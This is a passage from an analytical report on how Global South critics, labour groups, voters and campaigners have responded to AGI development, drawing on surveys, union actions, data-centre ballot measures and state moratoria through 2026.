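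Some writers on Africa also reject the idea that the continent has been left out of AI. Africans mine minerals for electronic devices, label data, moderate content and write software. These writers argue that Africans are already part of the AI industry but hold too many of its worst jobs, and that the remedy is better terms. Inviting Africans to a scenario workshop would do little to address that complaint.

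### Disagreement within the South

African thinkers disagree about how much of the Western inheritance to reject. Mohamed and colleagues cite the Kenyan novelist Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o, who wanted African writers and teachers to stop treating English as the natural language of learning. The Nigerian philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò criticises Ngũgĩ, among others, in *Against Decolonisation* (2022). He thinks "decolonisation" has become a label for rejecting anything with a colonial past, and that this denies African agency, because Africans have long taken up modern ideas and institutions for their own reasons. His argument implies that a Ghanaian engineer could want to build AGI without imitating anyone.

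The South African scholar Sally Matthews is sympathetic to critics of development, but asks them to take seriously the many Africans who want materially comfortable lives, and to stop assuming that a dignified life must look like life in a rich Western country. African governments mostly accept the word "development". The African Union's 2024 AI strategy, for example, is subtitled "Harnessing AI for Africa's Development and Prosperity".

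Public opinion is less enthusiastic. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports Pew Research Center surveys from 25 countries in the first half of 2025. The samples were nationally representative, and interviewers questioned people face to face in most of the poorer countries. The table gives percentages for eight countries of the Global South, with the United States for comparison.

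| Country | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned | Had heard a lot about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 48 | 37 | 10 | 22 |
| Argentina | 39 | 41 | 13 | 24 |
| Mexico | 35 | 47 | 13 | 19 |
| Indonesia | 32 | 49 | 14 | 18 |
| Kenya | 31 | 43 | 17 | 12 |
| South Africa | 30 | 42 | 18 | 30 |
| Nigeria | 24 | 36 | 20 | 17 |
| India | 19 | 39 | 16 | 14 |
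| United States | 50 | 38 | 10 | 47 |

People who were mainly concerned about AI outnumbered those who were mainly excited in all eight countries, though only narrowly in India and Nigeria. Brazilians were about as worried as Americans, and people in the other seven countries were less worried. About a quarter of Indians and a fifth of Nigerians gave no answer. Fewer than half of people in India and Kenya had heard even a little about AI, so a lot of the answers must be first reactions to the question.

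These results are gloomier than those of polls in which Indonesians and Thais look much more hopeful than Americans. This is probably partly because those polls were mostly conducted online, and internet users in poorer countries tend to be richer, better educated and more urban than average. Poushter and colleagues themselves find that people who use the internet almost constantly are more likely than others to be excited about AI.

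In June 2026, the research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Brazil, India, Indonesia, Nigeria and South Africa. Zhang and Johnson report in *AI becomes a top global concern* that just over a third placed AI among their main worries for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security.

Pew asked about AI in daily life, not about AGI, and people can be excited about a translation app without wanting superintelligence by 2030. The survey therefore doesn't show that people in the South want AI sooner or that they share the critics' objections. It supports the critics more on the question of who should be in charge. Across the 25 countries, a median of 37 percent of adults trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, and 27 percent trusted China. In India, 89 percent trusted their own country to do so, as did 74 percent in Indonesia.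 An arrangement in which Washington and Beijing set the rules for everyone, as in *AI 2040*, would start with little public trust in many places.

### Do predictions crowd out other futures?

O'Sullivan's December 2025 essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence* gives the fullest version of the claim about narrowing. O'Sullivan argues that as money flows into AGI, other kinds of AI go unfunded. Researchers who might have worked on AI for public purposes join laboratories scaling up language models, and "the future narrows to match the prediction". The essay lists existing alternatives. Te Mana Raraunga, a Māori network in New Zealand, and the First Nations Information Governance Centre in Canada treat data as something a community owns and must agree to share. Some unions are setting up trusts to control data about their members. Projects in the Global South use small, locally run systems in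 clinics, farming and schools.

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) describe one way narrowing can happen. In what they call a "goal lottery", researchers adopt a goal because of luck or incentives, without good scientific or social reasons. Deep learning, the method behind today's AI, was out of favour for decades, and its revival in the 2010s owed much to chips that happened to suit it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend replacing the single goal of AGI with many specific ones, and giving more disciplines and communities a part in choosing them.

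Measuring scales can have a similar effect. *Unsocial Intelligence* reports a criticism of the six levels that engineers use to grade self-driving cars, from no automation to full automation. Critics say the levels make driverless cars the natural goal, even though they seem neutral, and leave out other choices, such as a city's preference for more buses. Google DeepMind researchers modelled their "Levels of AGI" on this scale.

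The claim about narrowing depends on three conditions. First, AGI has to attract money and talent, which it plainly does. Second, that money would have to go to the alternatives if people stopped talking about AGI, which is much less certain. An investor who lost faith in superintelligence might put the money into office buildings instead of Māori data governance. Third, published scenarios have to help attract the money and talent. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) argues that common stories about AI shape decisions and so have material consequences. This seems right in general, but the paper doesn't measure how much money or research any one story has redirected. A good test would compare funders or universities that adopted AGI as a goal with similar ones that did not, and see what happened to their other projects.

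The race to AGI also produces tools that the alternatives use. Participants in the global half of the Washington workshop favoured open AI models trained on local data. Such projects often start from a model that a large company spent heavily to develop, so a smaller AGI industry might leave them with more researchers but worse tools. The history of deep learning supports both sides, because it shows that a good approach can be neglected for decades while it is out of fashion and still succeed later.

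O'Sullivan is least convincing about why people warn of catastrophe. The essay argues that these warnings help AI companies, whose leaders can present themselves as the only people responsible enough to build the technology they warn about. This fairly describes some executives, but not MIRI, which wants a way to switch AI development off, or *AI 2040*, which proposes delaying superintelligence by ten years. O'Sullivan also points out that experts have been promising human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the middle of the last century. That record was already a poor guide to current systems when the essay appeared, and it is a worse one now.

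Several of O'Sullivan's proposals would suit the people the essay criticises. Developers would have to show that a system was safe before releasing it, and international agreements would limit the most dangerous research. O'Sullivan would also give citizens' assemblies real authority over controversial uses of AI and put some computing power into public or cooperative ownership. *AI 2040* offers less on these points, since ordinary people take part in its plan mainly as voters and dividend recipients.

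If O'Sullivan is right about the money, the predictions become more accurate because investors and researchers are making them come true. The objection is then that a small number of people have chosen a future for everyone else, and forecasters cannot answer that objection by making better predictions.

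## What do labour critics say, and what power do workers have?

Labour critics focus more on how stories about AGI portray work than on who chose it as a goal. They complain that scenarios count the jobs AI will destroy but leave out unions and other collective action by workers, and that they obscure the human work AI depends on. Data workers have the least leverage over AI companies. Office workers have some where their unions are strong, and the AI companies' own staff probably have the most, at least for now.

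### Subjects or experts?

The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the industry, describes a "mythology around AGI" that presents workers as "subjects—or worse, collateral damage—of a great transformation", when they ought to be participants and experts in how the change happens. Because AGI is supposed to solve every kind of problem, people who can build or use AI come to count as experts on nursing or teaching too. Nurses and parents have fought for years for a say over particular AI systems, but have often received only a token one. They find AGI harder to challenge because a hospital can't test promises about what a future system will do for medicine, as it can with existing software.

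Part of this argument rests on doubts about AGI itself. The institute cites a 2025 survey in which 76 percent of AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI, and it says language models can only rework what people have already made. Progress in AI since then has badly weakened this part of the argument. The point about workers still holds, because the more AI can do, the more it matters who decides where to use it. But expertise alone doesn't give workers power over that decision. A hospital can ignore good advice from a nurse who knows why a system will fail on a night shift.

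In an interview with the AI Now Institute, Joan Kinyua, founding president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, argues that talk of "human capital" makes data workers invisible, though their labour has long powered AI. *AI 2027* only partly overlooks such work, since it budgets $4 billion for people who record themselves doing tasks. Even if every scenario described this work in detail, the workers would have agency only if they could make a company change its plans by withholding their labour.

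### Data workers

The best-documented organising by data workers has taken place in Kenya. Mathenge's *Data Workers Organizing* recounts how conditions at Sama, an outsourcing firm in Nairobi, led workers to form the African Content Moderators Union in 2023. Moderators remove violent or sexual material from social media. This is not always AI training, but the same firms often do both. At the end of that year, ten data workers started a separate collective. According to WageIndicator's *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers*, they wanted a trade union but found it difficult to form one in Kenya, so they founded an association in early 2025. Computer Weekly's *Kenyan AI workers form Data Labelers Association* reports that it gained 339 members in its first week. By June 2026 it had 1,100. Most keep their membership secret because they fear reprisals from the platforms that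 give them work, which must make a strike very hard to organise.

The association wants better pay, mental health care, better benefits and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements, according to 404 Media. It has also proposed a code of conduct that would give workers an employment contract with fair pay, breaks, freedom to organise and psychological support if they have to look at harmful material (AFP, 2025). Most data workers are freelancers or have short contracts, so they lack protections that employees normally have. OpenAI told AFP that it has strict rules for its subcontractors on safety, fair pay and workers' rights.

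WageIndicator, a foundation that collects data on pay, ran a survey with the association and reported the results in *Life After Meta* (2026). In the month before the survey, men earned an average of about $200 from their main platform or employer, and women about $170. Most earned at least the legal minimum for similar jobs. Only two in ten men, and none of the women, earned what WageIndicator calls a Living Tariff, which includes the costs self-employed people have to cover themselves, such as electricity and internet access. The figures are a rough guide at best, because the survey had only 57 responses, all from volunteers, and took place during heavy job losses.

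The association's gains so far are small. CloudFactory, another outsourcing company, now offers contracts of three or six months on new projects. That helps people who did not know whether they would have work the following week, but it falls far short of the terms in the code.

Money is unlikely to be the AI companies' main obstacle to raising pay. Suppose the association won an extra $400 a month for each of its 1,100 members, roughly tripling the average pay in the survey. This would cost about $5.3 million a year. The $4 billion in *AI 2027* is more than 700 times as much. Kenya has many more data workers than the association has members, but even fifty times the $5.3 million would be small compared with what the leading companies spend on chips. Winning everything they asked for on pay would therefore change these workers' lives but barely affect the speed of AI development.

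Lawsuits have had larger effects, some of them unwelcome to the workers. Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* describes a case in which 30 former moderators are suing Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion shillings (about $28 million, or nearly $1 million each). They allege abuse, intimidation and the dismissal of people who disobeyed. In earlier cases Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it, and in 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled that the moderators could sue.

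Meta has since ended its contract with Sama and withdrawn from Kenya, and more than 1,000 workers lost their jobs. In November 2026 Perrigo reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (2026) that Sama was closing down and selling its assets. The closure left those still working in Nairobi with one fewer employer. Sama had reason to blame its opponents, and losing Meta's business probably hurt it too. But if the lawsuits did contribute, former workers helped to bring down a contractor while the companies that had bought its services stayed in business.

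Companies can easily move this work between countries, which weakens data workers everywhere. After the first Kenyan lawsuits, a contractor moderated content for Meta from Ghana, where some moderators then prepared lawsuits of their own. The outsourcing industries of India and the Philippines together employ millions of English speakers. In 2023, Filipino freelancers on Remotasks, a platform owned by the American company Scale AI, complained of late and missing payments, but a platform that recruits worldwide does not depend on workers in any one country. Governments also compete for the jobs. Gathimba (2026) argues in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that Kenya's government has in effect taken Meta's side in a separate case because it wants outsourcing jobs.

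International rules could address this problem. According to The Standard (2026), the Data Labelers Association and other Kenyan groups called for a convention on platform work at the 2026 International Labour Conference in Geneva. Such a convention binds only the countries that ratify it, and a country hoping to attract the work might decide not to ratify it.

### Employees whose jobs AI may take over

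Hollywood's writers have won the best-known union contract on AI. In May 2023, about 11,500 members of the Writers Guild of America began a 148-day strike over AI, pay from streaming and the size of writing teams. Under the contract they won, a studio can't treat AI as a writer or use AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit or pay. It can't make writers use AI, and it has to tell them if material it gives them came from AI. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees. The contract did not ban AI or settle whether companies could train AI on old scripts.

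The writers had unusual advantages. Their union covers nearly all the people who write for the big studios, Hollywood's actors also went on strike that summer, and no AI in 2023 could have written a usable television series. American dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts were in a similarly strong position when they closed their ports for three days in October 2024. Their next contract kept a ban on fully automated terminals. Both groups constrained how employers could use a technology but did not constrain its developers, most of whom were not party to either negotiation.

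Few programmers have a union to do the same for them. Only 3.7 percent of Americans in computer and mathematical jobs belong to one, compared with 10 percent in other industries, according to figures cited in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026). Programmers mostly use petitions instead. More than 4,500 Google workers signed one asking for protection against layoffs, in a year when Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported $109.9 billion in revenue for a single quarter (TechSpot, *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections*, 2026). Nearly 100 of them rallied outside the headquarters on 16 July 2026 and delivered the petition to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. They wanted Google to guarantee severance pay and to offer voluntary departures before forcing anyone out (TechNews, *Google 員工總部集會抗議，4,500 人連署要皮查伊給就業保障*, 2026).

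The signatories made up only 2 or 3 percent of Alphabet's workforce, and they did not stop work. Even if Google met all their demands, people would still lose their jobs, though on better terms, and its AI projects would continue as before. In a scenario, these workers would therefore still be "only affected".

Meta cut about 8,000 jobs in spring 2026, a tenth of its workforce, and moved another 7,000 people to different work, as The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026) reports. It also considered shrinking some teams by up to 60 percent. According to Stan (2026), in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months*, Meta cancelled a second wave of layoffs because its AI agents did less than it had hoped. Protest had little to do with that decision, but it would have been a good moment for a union to bargain, because the company needed its employees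 more than its leaders had thought.

### Staff inside AI companies

Meta's employees also became data workers of a sort. In April 2026 the company announced that it would record mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots on its American staff's work computers, as Roytburg (2026) reported, citing Reuters. It wanted the recordings to train AI agents to use computers as people do. In a memo quoted in Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, the technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, looked forward to agents that "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them.

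Bosworth told employees they could not opt out. More than 1,500 signed a petition, and in June Meta let people pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time, according to The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked*. The petitioners, who eventually numbered more than 1,800, wanted Meta to scrap the programme "entirely, immediately, forever". Meta suspended it after an engineer discovered that people across the company could access the recorded data, including private conversations. The programme was still suspended two months later, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), and Meta indicated that participation would be optional if it resumed.

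The pause button was plausibly a response to the petition. Meta suspended the recording after the leak, and might well have continued otherwise. But fixing a security fault doesn't require making participation optional, so the protest probably influenced Meta's promise to do so. Meta has not said whether it ever trained a model on the recordings, so it is impossible to tell whether losing them delayed anything.

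In May 2026, staff at Google DeepMind in London asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. Computer Weekly reports that 98 percent of voting CWU members there backed the move. The staff wanted Google to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using its AI, and to restore a promise not to make AI weapons or surveillance tools. Google refused recognition but offered talks through ACAS, the British conciliation service, according to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*.

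The two sides did not agree. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that can order a ballot on recognition. The application would cover about 1,000 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report. A CWU officer complained that management had treated the talks as a box-ticking exercise. Google replied that it had acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides of the question.

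Steinhorn puts the number of staff at 1,200, expects a vote soon, and reports that the organisers want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. Management says a union could negotiate only over hours and holiday pay, and British law largely supports this position. A union recognised through the committee may bargain over pay, hours and holidays, but needs the employer's consent to discuss anything else. The staff could therefore win the vote and still have no formal say over military contracts.

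They would still have informal power. Steinhorn's sources say that the researchers have scarce skills, and that DeepMind worries about losing them and has had no layoffs in years. However, these sources support the union, and Bot Mutiny describes the people the union would cover as product-focused staff, who may be easier to replace than researchers. Without a ballot, one former researcher, Sofia Liguori, has already got DeepMind to look at changing its employment contract. She resigned over military work and published a clause that bars staff from criticising the company for life. Outsiders get much of what they know about AI companies from people who leave, so a change to that clause might matter to them as well as to staff.

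A company can later withdraw what it concedes to its staff. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse video from American military drones. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but other companies took over the work. In 2025 Google dropped the promise, and the DeepMind staff are now asking Google to restore it.

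### Can the people who train AI hold it up?

If AI companies need human work to train their systems, the people who do that work might be able to slow or redirect development by refusing to do it. This would only work if the companies continued to need them, enough people refused at once, and the companies had no quick substitute.

Companies still needed human examples in 2026. Meta explained in its internal announcement that models that were excellent at research and coding still lacked basic skills such as choosing from a dropdown menu. But developers have found several ways to use fewer people, including synthetic data, which is training material that AI systems produce. As early as 2022, Anthropic replaced human judgements about which answers were harmful with those of an AI model that followed a written list of principles. This method needs a few people to write the list instead of thousands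 to rate the answers.

Another substitute is the automated training environment, in which an AI attempts a task many times and a program checks the result. This suits mathematics problems with known answers and code that can be tested. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train a model, R1-Zero, to reason without first showing it solutions written by people. It is harder to write a program that can judge whether legal advice is sensible or a joke is funny, so companies still pay people to make these judgements, invent new tasks and write the marking schemes.

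AI training work increasingly goes to well-paid experts. Mercor, an American company that recruits doctors, lawyers and other professionals to train AI, reported average pay of more than $85 an hour in 2025. That September, xAI dismissed about 500 general data workers and announced a big expansion of its specialist team. A cardiologist is much harder to replace than someone who labels photographs, but experts usually have other work, train AI alone at home and may never meet a colleague. US competition law may also treat a joint refusal to work by independent contractors as an illegal boycott. A medical association could perhaps persuade its members not to train systems that diagnose patients, although developers could then recruit abroad.

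The bottleneck argument is therefore weak for data workers as a whole. They might delay one product for a few weeks if they all worked for the same contractor and it couldn't replace them, but they are unlikely to delay the whole industry. The argument that they could steer development has the further problem that most of their demands are about pay, contracts and health. If they won these demands, AI companies would treat them better but would probably build the same systems.

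Staff inside the companies are better placed to change what gets built, because some of them want to and their replacements would need time to learn the work. DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that they should unionise now, before companies can claim that AI can replace researchers too. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's staff face a similar deadline, because a strike would have little effect by September 2027.

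### What employment figures show so far

A forecaster could reply that workers do little in these scenarios because AI has so far given most of them little to react to. US unemployment was a little above 4 percent in early 2026, less than a percentage point higher than when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Many things besides AI could explain a rise that small.

The figures for young people are more worrying. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) cites a study by Stanford researchers of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI. Since ChatGPT came out, their employment had fallen by 16 percent relative to other workers, while that of older workers had not changed. This means that these young workers fell behind comparable groups, not that 16 percent of them lost a job. Other researchers dispute how much AI has affected employment.

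Tawil also describes two tests that help explain why AI could do well at professional tasks while most professionals kept their jobs. In one, from OpenAI, expert judges rated the work of GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, as at least equal to a human professional's 83 percent of the time. In the other, which used freelance projects that take a person several days, the best system tested by March completed only 4.17 percent to a human standard. Both results are several models old, and the second in particular may not last. Economists who expect slow change add that companies need years to reorganise around a new technology. New kinds of work may also replace the old. According to Tawil, three in five jobs in 2018 were in occupations that had appeared since 1940.

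If the Stanford figures are right, the decline they show is difficult for unions as well as for young people. It could happen largely because companies stop hiring, without dismissing anyone. People who were never hired can't organise a workplace or go on strike. The staff who could strike on their behalf are older and, so far, mostly secure in their jobs.

Organising can also give employers a reason to automate, which labour critics tend to overlook. Tawil says employers may prefer AI systems to people partly because AI systems never unionise. A union that wins higher pay or stricter rules gives its employer another reason, unless the contract also limits automation, as the dockworkers' does.

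Workers' main role in the development of AGI may still lie ahead, as the forecaster's reply suggests. But the writers went on strike before AI had taken many of their jobs, when the studios still could not make a series without them. If a union of junior programmers waited for conclusive employment figures, it might have few members left to strike.

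## What have protesters, voters and campaigners changed so far?

Residents who don't want a data centre next door have probably obstructed AI companies more than any union has. The companies need land, water and power lines, and the officials who approve these often have to win local elections. Marchers and petitioners have nothing comparable to withhold. All of these campaigns have attracted attention, but that doesn't show that they changed any rules, or that any new rules slowed or redirected AI development.

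### The votes of 3 November 2026

On the day of the 2026 midterm elections, voters in 10 American states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They sided against data centres in 40 of them, according to Bonatesta's *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026), written for Ballotpedia, a nonprofit that tracks American elections. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a rule that would have required a review of certain developments.

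Five of the measures ban data centres completely, and 12 ban most of them or only the large ones. Three, all in Maine, stop construction for six months. Another five set conditions. Grove City, Ohio, for instance, will hold a public vote on any development that covers more than 50 acres, draws more than 20 megawatts or needs more than 500,000 gallons of water a day. Voters in six places, or parts of them, rejected something that would have helped a developer, such as the rezoning of residential land in Wilmington, Ohio. The remaining nine measures were advisory.

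Twenty of the 41 votes banned or paused construction. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) overstates the results by describing every vote outside Harwood as a ban or a halt to all planned facilities. Mahoney also reports that 77 percent of voters rejected data centre development, and that citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures.

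Ohio had 21 ballot measures on data centres. According to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, several Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. The largest AI sites need a thousand megawatts or more, so the limit excludes them but still lets a hospital or a bank run its own servers. However, a ban only affects an AI company that wanted to build there. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, writes that some Ohio votes rejected an existing project, while others came from towns that had seen what happened to their neighbours.

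Few of these voters seem to have been trying to stop AGI. Mahoney quotes a Florida organiser who heard about electricity bills and data centres at almost every door, and other residents worry about water, noise and air pollution. A company can meet many of these objections by paying. Heatmap News' *America's AI Boom Is Coming Apart* (2026) describes a poll by the advocacy group GoodPower in which a binding promise to protect local electricity rates raised support for a data centre by as much as 14 points.

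### How much did local opposition stop?

Several organisations count the projects that opponents have stopped, and their counts differ. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) covers the first quarter of the year, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives Data Center Watch's figures for the second. For the third quarter, McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) summarises a count by Relae, and Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives a larger one.

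| Who counted | Period in 2026 | What they counted | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January to March | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April to June | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Relae | July to September | Cancelled | 16 | $64 billion |
| Heatmap | July to September | Cancelled | Not given | About $130 billion |
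| Heatmap | Year to early October | Cancelled | About 100 | At least $260 billion |
| RegLayer | Year to mid-October | Major projects delayed, withdrawn or blocked | At least 47 | Not given |

For the same three months, Heatmap's total is twice Relae's. Heatmap thinks even its own figure is too low, because only about 60 percent of projects disclose how much they plan to spend. But some of the cancelled billions would never have been spent anyway, because developers announce far more than they build and often apply in several places for a single data centre. Analysts told the *Financial Times* that only 35 percent of planned American data centres were "credible", Heatmap News reports.

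Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports a much smaller effect. It estimates that local bans are holding up 2.3 gigawatts of capacity, equal to about 6 percent of the 38 gigawatts expected to come online in 2027. The two sets of figures conflict less than they seem to, because a formal ban is only one way to stop a data centre. Of Relae's 16 cancellations, four followed zoning bans. Local governments refused permission in seven others, and the developer withdrew in the remaining five. Most bans probably cover places where nobody had proposed to build, but some may have deterred developers from applying, and no count would include those cases.

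Meanwhile the industry keeps growing. S&P Global expects American data centres to draw 82.3 gigawatts in 2026, 28 percent more than in 2025 and more than double the figure of three years ago. Growth might have been faster without the opposition, but how much faster is hard to say, because projects are also delayed by waits for grid connections and scarce electrical equipment. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported in February that as many as half of the data centres due to open worldwide this year could be late, and listed opposition alongside these other causes.

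There is little evidence on where rejected projects go. Kump (2026), in the newsletter essay *Where Do the Data Centers Go When Every Town Says No?*, says that so far they go "wherever saying no isn't an option". That is plausible, because a company can train an AI almost anywhere with enough power, so a project refused by one county can usually move to another. The first county's residents have then changed where the data centre is built, which matters a good deal to them, but they haven't affected the AI itself. To slow development, they would need many other places to refuse as well, or the state to do it for them.

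In Britain, two campaign groups, Foxglove and Global Action Plan, went to court to challenge the government's approval of a data centre at Iver, west of London. In January 2026 ministers conceded that they had been wrong to approve it. This was a clear victory against one approval, but Britain's general policy stayed as favourable to data centres as before.

### Pauses in New York and Texas

On 14 July 2026, New York became the first US state to pause large new data centres. Governor Kathy Hochul stopped those that need more than 50 megawatts while officials study their effects on the grid, water and air (Data Center Watch, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, 2026). The pause can last up to a year (ABC News, *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*, 2026). At the time, large electricity users were seeking connections in the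 state for more than 12 gigawatts of combined demand, though not all of them were data centres and many would have dropped out of the queue. Maine's legislature approved a pause earlier in the year, but the governor vetoed it.

Texas matters more to AI companies, and events there show how quickly a politician's interest in restricting data centres can pass. *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (Mesa, 2026) reports that Abbott, the Republican governor, signed 20-year tax breaks for data centres in 2015 and was still calling Texas the "epicenter of AI development" in November 2025. By the following June, when he was campaigning for re-election and rural communities were angry, he wanted to keep AI data centres out of rural neighbourhoods and abolish the tax break. In August he stopped approvals to power up large new data centres. About 300 projects faced possible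 delays, though the order did not cover many others, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). On 21 September he extended the pause to environmental permits, a move that Cobler (2026), in *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*, describes as the latest in a series of escalating steps before the election. Abbott lifted the pause after the election, according to Mesa.

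In October, two advocacy groups found that some construction permits had gone through the regulator's automated filing system despite the pause. The regulator suspended 17 approvals, shut the system down and asked for applications on paper. The campaigners' work made a weak rule stronger for a few weeks.

Abbott lost to the Democrat Gina Hinojosa, who had predicted for months that he would lift the pause after the election. Ten days after the vote, his office told the regulator that the state's grid operator had finished gathering information, though the operator did not expect to publish its findings until 10 December. By 16 November the regulator was issuing permits again, and one of the first went to a gas power plant for a $24 billion data centre that SpaceX plans in the Rio Grande Valley.

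Abbott's freeze on environmental permits lasted eight weeks. Nobody can prove that he imposed it to win votes, but the dates fit that explanation. If he did, voters constrained him only while they could still punish him. Hinojosa takes office on 19 January 2027 and promises a new pause until the legislature passes permanent protections. She says she doesn't hate data centres, and a rich company could accept the laws she wants and still build. Those laws would require union labour, forbid secret agreements and make developers show that households won't pay more for power or water.

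### Marches and polls

*AI 2027* imagines 10,000 people marching against AI in Washington in late 2026. The actual marches were much smaller, with a few hundred people walking past AI companies' offices in London in February 2026 and a few hundred more doing the same in San Francisco the following month. The San Francisco marchers wanted the heads of the leading companies to promise to pause if their rivals did too. In September 2025, a handful of activists went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and Google DeepMind's in London. Newspapers covered these protests, but no law followed from them, and no company is known to have changed its plans.

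The scenario thus overestimated street protest, at least marches of this kind, but it left out the local votes, in which far more than 10,000 people took part. It also places its marchers in a paragraph about jobs, whereas most of the real ones feared that AI would escape human control. Anger about electricity bills has mobilized more people than either concern, but AGI scenarios hardly mention it.

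Polls come closer to the scenario. In March 2026 NBC News found that 26 percent of American voters had positive feelings about AI and 46 percent had negative ones, a net rating of −20. In the scenario, OpenBrain's net rating in July 2027 is −35, with almost the same share of people positive. But NBC asked about a technology, while the fictional poll is about a company, and people who like their chatbot may still dislike the firm that makes it. The fictional poll also takes place 16 months later, after much bigger upheavals.

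In the scenario *AI 2027*, 20 percent of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem after the leak. Mesa reports that 56 percent of voters in NBC's November 2026 exit poll called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. These figures are not directly comparable, because a voter can have several major factors but only one most important problem, and NBC's question also counted voters who were thinking only of a local data centre.

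Gallup found in March that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area. The AP's survey of the November electorate, which Kump cites, found that about three in four did. Only 46 percent told NBC that they felt negative about AI, so a fair number of people must oppose local data centres without feeling negative about the technology. Kump points out that many of them will have used a chatbot to choose presents.

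### The call to prohibit superintelligence

Some campaigners want to stop the most advanced AI. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published a statement calling for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. More than 100,000 people signed within days. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, as well as Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Prince Harry.

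With those signatories, the call for a prohibition was bound to get attention, but no government has adopted it, and the companies it was aimed at are still trying to build superintelligence. The same institute's open letter of March 2023, which asked for a six-month pause, had a similar result. Most signatories can't withhold anything the companies need. Researchers at the companies could withhold their work, and a few signed, but they kept working.

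A petition may still have slower effects. It shows politicians that the position has respectable supporters on the left and the right, and makes it less odd for others to endorse it. In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI has persuaded more than 100 parliamentarians to back binding rules on the most powerful AI systems, though Parliament has not passed any. If it eventually does, the campaign's contribution will be hard to separate from the effect of any accident or scandal in the meantime.

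### Laws and election money

Campaigners have had more success with modest laws. In 2024 they supported a California bill, SB 1047, that would have made developers take precautions against catastrophic harm, but the governor vetoed it after heavy industry lobbying. A year later he signed a milder bill, SB 53, which several advocacy groups had sponsored. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise the alarm. The law could help outsiders learn what goes on inside a company like OpenBrain, but it is unlikely to have slowed anybody down, because the leading companies had mostly published such plans already.

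Campaigners also helped defend states' power to pass AI laws. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Child safety groups, unions and musicians had campaigned against the ban, but so had state attorneys general and governors of both parties, and it is impossible to tell whose opposition was decisive. The dispute continued in December 2025, when President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

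The technology industry has responded by spending on elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a fund that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Ruddock writes that organisations linked to it spent millions of dollars on races from South Carolina to Arizona, with little success. One affiliate concentrated on Ohio, where Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after calling his Republican opponent "the face of data centers".

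Ruddock's article is an opinion piece by someone who sympathises with the opponents. The poor results of the industry's candidates don't prove that the advertising failed, since the candidates might have done worse without it. The results also don't show that data centres decided these elections. Democrats gained at least 262 state legislative seats nationwide, according to Bonatesta, and Ruddock acknowledges that voters were also concerned about grocery prices, corruption and immigration raids.

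Results for a few offices, though, could change what companies pay. Democrats took control of Georgia's Public Service Commission, which regulates electricity companies, for the first time since 1996. The state has many new data centres, and utility bills were a central issue in the campaign. In Texas, 23 of the 31 state senators already back repealing a data centre tax break that could cost the state a projected $3.3 billion. Losing the tax break would raise companies' costs, but they spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year and would be unlikely to stop building because of it.

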